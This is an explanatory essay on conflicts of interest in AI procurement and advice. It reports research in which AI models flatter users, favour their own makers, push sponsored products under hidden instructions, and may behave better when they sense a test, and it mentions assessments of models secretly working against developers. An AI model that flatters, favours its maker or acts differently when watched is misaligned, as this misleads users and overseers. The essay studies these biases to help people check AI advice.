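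### Licensed private auditors

Governments could hire enough specialists to inspect frontier developers directly, or they could license private auditors and require developers to hire one. People who agree that developers shouldn't judge their own work are divided over using private auditors.

Supporters of private auditors doubt that a government could hire experts quickly enough or keep up with new models. Brundage and colleagues do not want to rely only on governments for technical knowledge and speed. Competing auditors might also find better methods than a single agency would, and an auditor that works for several developers can recognise a weakness it has seen elsewhere.

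Opponents of licensing can argue that auditors compete for clients, and a developer may prefer one who is cheap, quick and undemanding. A licence could make this problem worse if it convinced the public that all auditors were equally strict. If the law also protected approved developers from some lawsuits, they would have more reason to seek approval but less reason to prevent failures that the auditor had overlooked.

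The hardest question is whether a government that can't judge AI models can judge their auditors. It could partly check them by comparing several auditors' work on the same developer, or by having a second team repeat part of an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. They model it on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

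Suppose this body repeats 10% of all audits and detects careless work half the time. A careless auditor then has a 5% chance of losing its licence. If the licence is worth 20 million dollars in future profit, the expected loss is 1 million, which is enough to deter an auditor who would save 500,000 by cutting corners. If the licence is worth only 8 million, the expected loss is 400,000, which is too little to deter that auditor. The body would then have to repeat more audits or get better at detecting careless ones.

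The government would also have to be willing to withdraw auditors' licences. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer, withdrawing one firm's licence might leave developers with nobody to hire, and the firms would know this. Private auditing therefore seems promising only if the government has its own specialists and there are several capable auditors. Until then, a public team should at least be able to repeat the most important tests.

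### Reading an evaluator's report

When asked about its underlying model, the network operator's vendor may send the chief executive an evaluator's report. As with a benchmark score, the head of internal audit should first check that the evaluator tested the version for sale, with the same safeguards in place.

The evaluation may also cover the wrong topic. An assessment of whether a model deceives its developers provides little evidence about whether it will mistake one circuit breaker for another. A good result on deception might make the operator more willing to trust the system's own records, but it can't replace the 3,000 test plans.

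The head of internal audit should then find out who paid for the work, what access the developer refused, and whether it removed any evidence. If the report doesn't include this information, the evaluator may be able to provide it by phone. An evaluator who isn't allowed to answer can usually say so.

The operator can also choose an auditor to check the vendor's claims. Suppose the vendor promises that a person will review every safety alert within an hour. The auditor could select 200 alerts from the vendor's records and see when someone opened each one. If the vendor refuses to allow this check, the chief executive should give the promise little weight.

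The chief executive also needs to read inconclusive findings carefully. If Apollo couldn't see enough to judge whether a model secretly works against its developers, a salesperson could still truthfully say that independent assessors found no evidence that it does. The chief executive should ask how likely the assessors were to find such evidence if it existed.

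## AI systems as advisers

The network operator's chief executive now has the vendor's proposal, the consultancy's analysis, an evaluator's report on the underlying model and the results of 3,000 test plans. If the file runs to 1,500 pages, a chief executive who reads 40 pages an hour would get through only 120 in the three hours set aside. An AI assistant could process the whole file in minutes for a few dollars. The chief executive could also ask it about confusing parts without revealing to the technology chief which ones they were.

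Engelland (2026) writes in *AI as executive advisor* that leaders quietly consult AI on decisions, some of them worth millions of dollars. He works for Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, so he has some stake in the practice. He also notes that the practice rarely makes the news when it goes well, so the known cases are mostly failures.

An AI assistant earns no fee, but its answers may still lean towards what the user hopes to hear, what suits its maker, or what a sponsor has paid for. It may also be wrong, possibly in the same way for everyone who asks.

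### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 was an extreme case of sycophancy.

Krafton, a South Korean games company, faced a $250 million bonus payment to one of its studios. Its head of corporate development warned the chief executive that dismissing the studio's founders would not cancel the payment and would invite a lawsuit. The chief executive bypassed his legal team and asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying. He followed the detailed, multi-stage plan it gave him. In spring 2026, a Delaware court ruled against Krafton and ordered it to reinstate the studio's head. The court also noted that executives must exercise "independent human judgment", Engelland reports.

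Engelland blames an AI that gave the chief executive the answer he wanted. That may be right, but the chief executive had asked how to avoid the payment, not whether he should try, and a model that just answers the question could have produced the same plan. The case is better evidence that a leader can use an assistant to avoid advice he dislikes. His own lawyers would probably have repeated the warning, and others in the company would have known about it.

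An agreeable assistant's objections can still be useful. Suppose half of all critical AI systems are unsound. The chief executive tells the assistant that the company wants to buy a system, and the assistant then objects to 30% of unsound systems and 3% of sound ones. An objection raises the probability that the system is unsound from 50% to 91%. Without an objection, the probability falls only to 42%.

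### Bias towards the maker

AI developers want to sell their products to the same leaders who ask their models for advice. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether this conflict of interest affects the answers. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven developers and asked 21 of those developers' models to discuss them, using 25 kinds of request. Other models then graded how favourable each answer was. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, so they could not choose the analysis with the most striking result.

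Some developers have worse scandals than others, and some models are milder about every company, so the analysis adjusted for both differences. It estimated each developer's partiality, which is how much more favourably its models treat stories about that developer than stories about other developers. A value of 1 would mean that its models were entirely favourable about their maker and entirely unfavourable about all other developers.

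| Developer | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The evidence of partiality is strong for the first four developers, and there is none for the other three. On the graders' scale of 1 to 5, xAI's partiality is about 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's is about 0.14, which is too small to notice in a single conversation.

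In one answer, Claude Opus 4.7 discussed a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and advised the user to keep the subscription. Finke and Casper selected this answer as especially favourable, so most would be less favourable. A user who saw only this one might still have found it reasonable.

For each of the four developers whose models were partial, the newest model was the least partial. Developers may be getting better at preventing the bias, or newer models may behave better because they detect that they are being tested. At least 23 answers from two Claude models mentioned a possible test, always in response to news from after the models' training had ended. With only three models per developer, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

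The experiment does not show the cause. A developer could train its models to protect its reputation deliberately or by accident, for example by training them on employees' flattering texts about the company. A model might also develop the tendency without being trained to. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks it to be even-handed on political and social topics, but also to be cautious about actions that could harm Anthropic's reputation. Finke and Casper think these two instructions are in tension.

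Models do not favor their makers in every test. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely it is that language models will lead by 2035 to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Some versions of the question included a post tagged with the name of an AI company. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the same estimate when the tag named OpenAI, their maker, as when there was no tag, in thousands of answers each. This was a single forecasting question, but it suggests that a model can be biased about its maker's scandals without being biased about everything that affects its maker.

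In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. When the researchers told a model that it was a different one, its preference shifted to the new identity. A vendor that gives its assistant a name and tells it whom it works for might therefore create a bias towards the vendor, whichever developer trained the model. But word associations are very different from advice on a contract, and discussions of scandals are also different, though less so. None of these experiments tested whether a model recommends its maker's products to a company choosing a supplier.

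### Advice that a sponsor influences

The company that runs an assistant can give the model instructions that users normally don't see. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with instructions that mentioned a sponsor. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026.

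Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The hidden instructions described a booking site with three sponsoring airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai and could choose between a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at a similar time for $500 to $700. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time, and the OpenAI models did so 53% of the time.

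The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because a model graded the answers. For the same replies from the ten models, the share of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the grader.

The site's commission had little effect on the models' recommendations. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from 500 to 200,000 dollars increased it by about 80 points. If newer models behave similarly, a chief executive who wants a cheap solution may do better not to begin by mentioning a large budget.

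In another experiment, users asked to book the cheaper airline, but GPT-4o still brought up the sponsored alternative in 79 of 100 trials. It clearly disclosed the sponsorship in only 29% of those. When instructed to promote payday lenders, both OpenAI models mentioned payday loans to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials.

Maier and colleagues then added a short sentence to the user's flight request and measured how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

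| Sentence added to the request | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight at an acceptable time | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

Maier and colleagues recommend asking the model for a table, which is easy and clearly worked. But the most successful instruction also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. That rule was nearly as effective without a table, so it may account for most of the improvement.

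A network operator has to judge a switching system on more than price. It can give the assistant the page of criteria that the chief executive signed before the tests, and ask for a table that compares the AI system, the ordinary scheduling program and more planners on each criterion. This leaves less room for a sponsor's influence than asking which option is best.

A warning label seems to help much less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 e-book readers to choose a book they would receive. The researchers had secretly made a random fifth of the catalogue "sponsored". Readers who used an ordinary search page with these books near the top chose one 22.4% of the time, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. A chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally raised this to 26.8%, but the increase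 was not statistically significant.

When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people, 61.2% chose a sponsored book. Adding a warning and clear "Sponsored" labels reduced this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its persuasion lowered the share to 40.7%, but even fewer people correctly identified what it was promoting. The results did not differ significantly between the five recent models used.

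A chief executive with 45 million dollars at stake has more reason to be suspicious than someone choosing a free book. The persuaded readers also weren't obviously unhappy. They were about as likely as the others to keep the book instead of taking a dollar, though about 5 percentage points fewer kept it once they learned about the sponsorship. Still, a leader shouldn't assume that knowing about a sponsor is enough protection.

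Sellers can also influence an assistant through the text it reads, without paying anyone. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three commercial models to recommend skincare products. When all the products had the same specifications, the models chose well-known brands every time. This dominance ended when a competitor's rating was higher, even by less than 0.1 stars. Marketing language that claimed authority, including invented clinical evidence, also ended it, and had as much effect as a rating increase of up to 0.17 points. The vendor of the switching system wrote part of the chief executive's file, and that part may contain similar claims, such as "proven in the field". The chief executive should have the assistant summarise the test results before giving it the vendor's brochure.

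### Errors that everyone receives

A popular language model can give the same bad advice to millions of people, whereas a consultant with odd beliefs affects only a few dozen clients. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models forecast short-term share returns from past ones. The returns of individual shares tend to reverse, but the models predicted that recent trends would continue. Their forecasts were also too optimistic overall, and their ranges were too narrow. People make similar mistakes, and the researchers found the bias difficult to remove from the models.

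A trial of the switching system might show repairs getting faster for three months in a row. A model with this bias would predict that the improvement will continue, even if mild weather had caused it. If the technology chief, the consultancy and the chief executive all ask the same model, they may get the same forecast and take their agreement as confirmation.

### Whether people notice a wrong answer

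A biased or mistaken assistant would do less harm if its users checked what it told them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". In three experiments, 1,372 participants worked on seven reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Many could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers secretly made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and a confident wrong answer to the others.

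In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. People with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. They also reported more confidence in their answers than people without it (77% versus 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

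The chatbot was useful on average despite this. If it gives the right answer with probability r, access to it improves accuracy whenever

71.0r + 31.5(1 − r) > 45.8, so r > 36%.

This assumes that people would use a chatbot in the same way however accurate it was. Recent models are right far more than 36% of the time on many questions, so relying on them is often sensible. Shaw and Nave also say that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. The danger for a critical system is that a leader may accept a rare wrong answer as confidently as the right ones. In the experiment, people who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

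When the chatbot was wrong, people who used it at least twice answered 12% of puzzles correctly with a 30-second limit per puzzle, compared with 20% with no time limit. In another experiment, the researchers paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time instead of 20%, but because they received both payment and feedback, it's unclear which one helped. Leaders have plenty of incentive to be right, but with critical AI systems they may wait years for feedback.

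Wharton Executive Education (2026) says these findings matter to anyone who manages people. But the participants came from a university laboratory and an online recruitment service. A chief executive deciding on a large contract may be more sceptical than a student solving a puzzle. Shaw called the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map of AI use", according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

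### When human advisers use AI

A leader who never uses a chatbot may still receive its advice through somebody else. In 2025, Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report that contained fabricated references, a well-known error in language models' writing. The government had paid for expert judgement, but it could not tell from the report how much of the work experts had done or checked.

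Outside evaluators use AI too. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack used AI agents for much of their analysis and acknowledged in their report that the agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, and often lacked key details.

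Missing details are harder to spot than fabricated references. Anyone can check whether a reference exists, but someone has to read all 10,000 messages to notice that a summary left out the important one, and the agents were supposed to make that reading unnecessary. The researchers disclosed this problem. A consultancy that charges for its experts' time has less reason to, so clients should ask which parts of the analysis a person has checked.

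Executives should also ask whose model did the analysis. If a developer used its own model to rate its safety work, the model would have the same conflict of interest as when it discusses the company's scandals. There is some evidence that hiding which company's model wrote an answer helps. Finke and Casper did not tell their grading models this, and they found no partiality in the grading.

### Checks that take little time

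The chief executive can ask the assistant for the case against the purchase. Engelland describes a more elaborate version of this, in which his colleague Zafar Khan built two AI advisers, one to focus on a technology chief's concerns and the other on a finance chief's. When the manufacturer Eaton announced a 9.5-billion-dollar acquisition, one explained why the technology would be in demand and the other questioned whether the price made sense. Engelland argues that leaders who see both views will ask better questions. That is plausible, but the example doesn't show that anyone made a better decision, and two advisers that run on the same model may make the same errors.

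An AI assistant can write a persuasive case against a good system, so such a case is not evidence that the system is bad. It is most useful as a list of things to look up. If it includes the risk that the vendor could replace the underlying model without notice, the chief executive can check whether the contract allows that.

The evidence for hiding one's own view from an AI adviser is indirect. Moore and colleagues reported that people reason more self-critically when they don't know what their audience thinks, but a language model may not react as people do. The chief executive can test this by opening two new conversations with the same file, saying in one that the company intends to buy the system and in the other that it intends to reject it. If each answer supports the stated intention, neither deserves much weight, and the chief executive should ask again without mentioning an intention.

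Using models from rival makers has better support, because Finke and Casper found large differences between developers. They recommend that journalists and researchers working on politically charged topics either do this or use no AI. The network operator should find out which developer made the model in the vendor's system, then ask another company's assistant about that model. But a rival's assistant could be biased against it. The partiality figures do not show whether models are gentler about their own maker or harsher about its competitors. All these developers also earn money when companies buy AI, so comparing their models' answers may do little to correct a bias towards buying an AI system instead of hiring planners.

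Tracing claims to documents takes the most time but protects against the most kinds of error, because it can catch a false claim whether it came from flattery, a sponsor or an honest mistake. The chief executive should pick out the claims that would change the decision if they were false, ask the assistant for the document and page behind each, and read those pages. Eight such claims at ten minutes each would take 80 minutes of the three hours. Random spot checks are not enough, because if 10% of the claims in a summary are false, checking five has only a 41% chance of finding a false one, and checking 20 would still miss them all 12% of the time.

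For example, the assistant may write that the system passed 3,000 tests, including tests in storm conditions. The page supporting that claim would show that only 150 of those tests were run in storms, too few to rule out a 1% failure rate in such conditions.

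## Disclosure, payment rules and separation of roles

The network operator's chief executive may catch a false claim by tracing eight claims to their documents. But the consultancy will still earn far more if the company buys the AI system, and this can influence what it looks for and how it words its findings. In increasing order of strictness, the company could ask the consultancy to disclose its interest, change how it pays for the advice, or bar the consultancy from installing the system. The best experiments concern disclosure and payment, while the case for separating roles rests mostly on reasoning and past scandals.

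### Coins and houses

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure. Disclosure is cheap, and nobody has to give up any income. It is meant to let people who know about an adviser's interest discount the advice by the right amount.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the details. The 147 students were either estimators, who guessed the value of six jars, or advisers. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion and then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away.

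Estimators earned $5 for guessing a jar's value to within 50 cents and less for a worse guess. Some advisers were paid on the same scale. The others earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50. In one of the two groups with these advisers, a note in large bold type told estimators about this incentive. All advisers also wrote down their private estimates of the jar's value and earned a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could measure how much they exaggerated.

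| Average in dollars (true value 18.16) | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | 15.62 | 16.79 | 16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.25 |

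Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which advisers exaggerated. Advisers with an undisclosed interest suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed, and those with a disclosed interest suggested $7.10 more. Estimators who knew about the interest departed from the advice by only about $2.50 more than those who didn't, and that difference could be due to chance.

After disclosure, individual guesses were further from the truth than in the other groups. The average guess was only two cents below the true average because most people underestimated the jars' value and the inflated advice happened to make up for this. The estimators' loss of earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

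A second experiment addressed this weakness by using a task that people could judge better. The 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds and had a photograph, a map and basic facts about each house. Advisers also knew each house's tax valuation and what similar houses had sold for. Advisers who had to disclose their interest copied out the warning by hand.

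Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,000 on average without disclosure and $255,000 with it, an increase of about $19,000. This time, estimators clearly discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict of interest, but only by about $14,000. Estimators earned $1.37 per house without disclosure and $0.87 with it, a statistically significant difference.

### Why advisers exaggerate and listeners believe them

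Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour, which *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines in later studies. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate more to compensate. The adviser may also feel less guilty about exaggerating, because the listener has been warned and can look after themselves. A sincere consultant could be prone to the second without noticing.

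Listeners find it hard to discount conflicted advice correctly because they need to know how much an interest of a certain size changes this particular adviser's advice. They also tend to trust their own advisers. Many patients believe that gifts from drug companies influence doctors in general, but few think their own doctor would be affected. Some listeners may take a disclosure as a sign of honesty and trust the adviser more.

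Numbers are especially hard to ignore. In an experiment by Cain and Moore, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. Before answering, they saw a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone who wanted a high answer, or from someone who wanted a low one. Others read that it was random, or that its source might have wanted to influence them. None of these warnings had a significant effect, and the students' answers still followed the figures they had seen.

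The vendor's claim that its system restores power 30% faster could influence the chief executive in the same way, even after the tests contradict it. Writing down an estimate of the benefit before opening the vendor's proposal would help, because the chief executive could then compare two numbers instead of adjusting the vendor's.

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and colleagues, disclosure often reduced people's trust in the advice but increased the pressure they felt to follow it. If a consultant discloses that her firm will earn 9 million dollars from the installation, refusing may feel like taking the money away from her or calling her dishonest. The chief executive should therefore not decide while the consultant is in the room.

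### When disclosure helps

Cain doesn't think these experiments show that disclosure generally does harm. He expects it to help people who know from experience how much to discount the advice, such as institutional investors, experienced lawyers and managers in government agencies. That might include a purchasing manager who has dealt with 50 software vendors, but probably not a chief executive who buys one agent system in a decade.

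Feedback did not reduce the harm in either experiment, but participants received it for only two or three rounds. Other researchers have found that disclosure works better when advisers face feedback, sanctions or professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas doctors and consultants who mislead people usually believe what they say.

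Competition may matter more than disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy again used jars of coins, this time to study advisers who had a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Clients as large as the operator would have more trouble punishing a bad adviser, because they can't check the advice the way one can count the coins in a jar.

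All these experiments tested whether people can adjust for an adviser's conflict of interest after receiving the advice. A leader can also use a disclosure earlier, to decide whom to hire and for which questions. This doesn't require estimating how much the conflict has skewed the advice. For example, if a consultancy discloses that it would earn $9 million from a purchase, the chief executive can ask it for test results and have someone else make the recommendation.

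### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

The best evidence on payment comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure the pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. The rules looked strict, because an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

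But the plants chose and paid their own auditors. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, while plants reported paying an average of 24,000. Some auditors evidently invented readings instead of taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for it and left the rest under the old rules. For the chosen plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received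 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the plants that no longer chose and paid them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

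Average pollution from plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a standard deviation being the typical spread of readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollution. The decrease was mainly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

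The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions in pollution, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports led plants to cut pollution only when they risked a penalty. The regulator issued a closure warning or had utilities cut off in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

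The experiment could not show which part of the package mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues think that higher pay alone would have achieved little, because auditors could have kept the money and carried on as before. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software that leaves neither the auditor nor the regulator any choice.

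The network operator can copy some of this. If three firms are qualified to check the AI system's 3,000 test plans, the head of internal audit can draw lots and pay the winner a fixed fee. A second firm can then recheck a random 600 plans, which would cost 18,000 dollars at the planners' rate. If the first firm carelessly passed ten dangerous plans, the second would have an 89% chance of finding at least one.

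The operator could also plant faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal to change something secretly and see whether the inspector reports it. For example, the head of internal audit could mix 20 plans with known faults into the 3,000. A firm that looked at only half the plans would miss about ten of the faulty ones.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. The companies that issue debt pay the large agencies to rate it, and they want a good rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, these agencies also rated collateralised debt obligations, securities backed by a pool of loans or other debts.

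Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that suggest this harmed the ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency, the business-oriented team that rated debt obligations and an internal team that monitored them. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

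The second finding is that people at the same agency, with access to much of the same information, reached different conclusions about the same securities when their jobs differed. An AI company or consultancy may likewise have a technical team that knows more about a product's faults than the team that presents it, so a client should ask to speak to the engineers who support existing installations.

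The evidence is weaker than in Gujarat because nobody assigned the ratings at random. Companies that bring an agency a lot of business may be harder to rate for other reasons. Still, a few agencies dominated this market, and each had a valuable reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues take the evidence as a sign that reputation alone does not keep reports reliable.

In 2008, New York's Attorney General made an agreement with the credit rating agencies under which issuers had to pay for ratings upfront. An agency then gets its fee even if the issuer dislikes the rating, but the issuer can still give the next contract to another agency.

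### A common fund for AI assessments

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund instead of paying their own assessors. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies, then spending $19 billion to $100 billion. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and an independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society.

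Besides the fund, the proposal would require assessors to meet entry criteria and move to another developer after a set period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and developers that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, start the fund.

Pooling developers' payments would free evaluators from the fear of losing a contract after a harsh report, as long as the developers don't control the fund. If five developers each supplied a fifth of the money and could leave at will, a displeased developer could cut the budget by 20%. Contributions should therefore be binding for several years, or required by law.

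The Gujarat results are encouraging for this plan, but AI evaluations are harder to check than pollution readings. Pollution has a legal limit and is measured with standard instruments, so a second visit can show whether the first auditor reported honestly. Two competent, honest evaluators might still disagree about whether a model hides its intentions. An accuracy bonus could work for finding planted faults or for tests that others can repeat, but for broader judgements it might only reward evaluators for agreeing with each other.

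Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants, and a visit took about a day. But only a few organisations can assess a frontier developer, and they may need months to understand its systems. Random assignment could send a specialist in cyber attacks to look for deception. Duflo and colleagues say that complicated audits may need longer assignments, which would also give the auditor more time to become friendly with the client.

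The largest difference is that Gujarat's regulator could close a plant. A fund that developers set up voluntarily would have no such power, so even accurate reports from its assessors could leave developers' behaviour unchanged. The worst developers might also refuse to join. Even in Gujarat, where the law required an audit, about 30% of plants filed no report in a given year, and under the old rules these seem to have included especially dirty plants.

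### Separating advice from other business after Enron

By 2000, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, and often sold both to the same client. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing the company. Banks had a similar conflict. Cain reports that Enron paid investment banks 323 million dollars in underwriting fees between 1986 and 2001. Of the 16 analysts who followed Enron, 11 still recommended its shares less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy.

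The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limited the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit. It also created a non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies and can investigate and fine auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, spoke in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not include this requirement in the Act.

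These limits removed one reason for an auditor to please a client, but the client still pays for the audit and can choose another auditor next time. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any market that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. Researchers therefore can't say how well complete separation would have worked.

A leader who hires a consultancy can go further than the law did, because a single contract doesn't have to suit a whole industry. The leader can buy advice from one firm and installation from another.

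### American rules for government contractors

Government agencies have the same problem as the operator. *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a commentary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists three categories of conflict in American procurement law that have emerged from court and tribunal decisions. "Biased ground rules" means that a contractor helps write the requirements for a contract it may later win. "Impaired objectivity" means that the contractor's other interests could distort its judgement. "Unequal access to information" means that the contractor has learned something its competitors don't know.

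The operator's consultancy could have all three. It might write the specification so that only a complicated system meets it, judge a product it hopes to install, and see rival installers' prices in the process.

In the best-known recent case, McKinsey worked for the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines in the United States, while also working for makers of opioid painkillers. The agency's decisions affected those other clients, which could have impaired McKinsey's objectivity. The overlap alone doesn't show that the firm's advice to the agency was biased. But advice on how to regulate medicines is a credence good, so the agency could hardly have ruled out bias by reading it.

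A consultancy in this position can put separate teams on the two clients and forbid them to share files. This protects confidential information but does much less to keep the advice objective, because partners who share the firm's profits gain from keeping both clients happy. Neither client's contract discloses the fees the firm earns from the other, so a client has to ask about them.

Congress called for clearer federal rules on organisational conflicts of interest in 2022, but agencies still lack them. An earlier proposal, made in 2011, was withdrawn ten years later. A new one, published in January 2025, would add a section on these conflicts to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs how agencies buy goods and services (Federal Register, 2025). According to PolicyRisk's *Government Finally Notices Contractors Might Have Conflicts of Interest*, it would require bidders to disclose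 relevant relationships with clients and industry, explain how they would deal with any conflict, and report new conflicts during the contract.

Then the government began to rewrite the whole regulation. Agencies apply the new text through temporary exceptions to the old one while formal rulemaking continues, as George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) explains. Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* reports that the rewrite left out the 2025 proposal on conflicts, which the responsible council plans to handle separately. The existing conflict rules are in Part 9 of the regulation. Hogan Lovells's *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) describes proposed rules from June 2026 that cover Part 3, where the new section would go, but not Part 9. Private companies would be unwise to wait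 for this process to produce a model clause.

### What separation costs

Strict rules exclude some of the people who know most. If five consultancies understand agent systems for electricity networks and four of them also install such systems, barring advisers from installation work may leave the operator with one bidder. Government agencies face this problem too. According to an interview with a procurement lawyer summarised by PubKGroup, agencies that lack expertise depend on potential contractors to help write their requirements.

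An independent firm may charge more, because it can't make up for a low fee with later work. Say that it asks for 600,000 dollars instead of the consultancy's 400,000. In the earlier example, a favourable recommendation raised the chance of a purchase from 40% to 80%, and an unsuitable system cost the operator at least 14 million. If q is the probability that the system is unsuitable, and the consultancy would recommend it anyway, independence is worth the extra 0.2 million whenever

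(0.8 − 0.4) × 14q > 0.2, so q > 4%.

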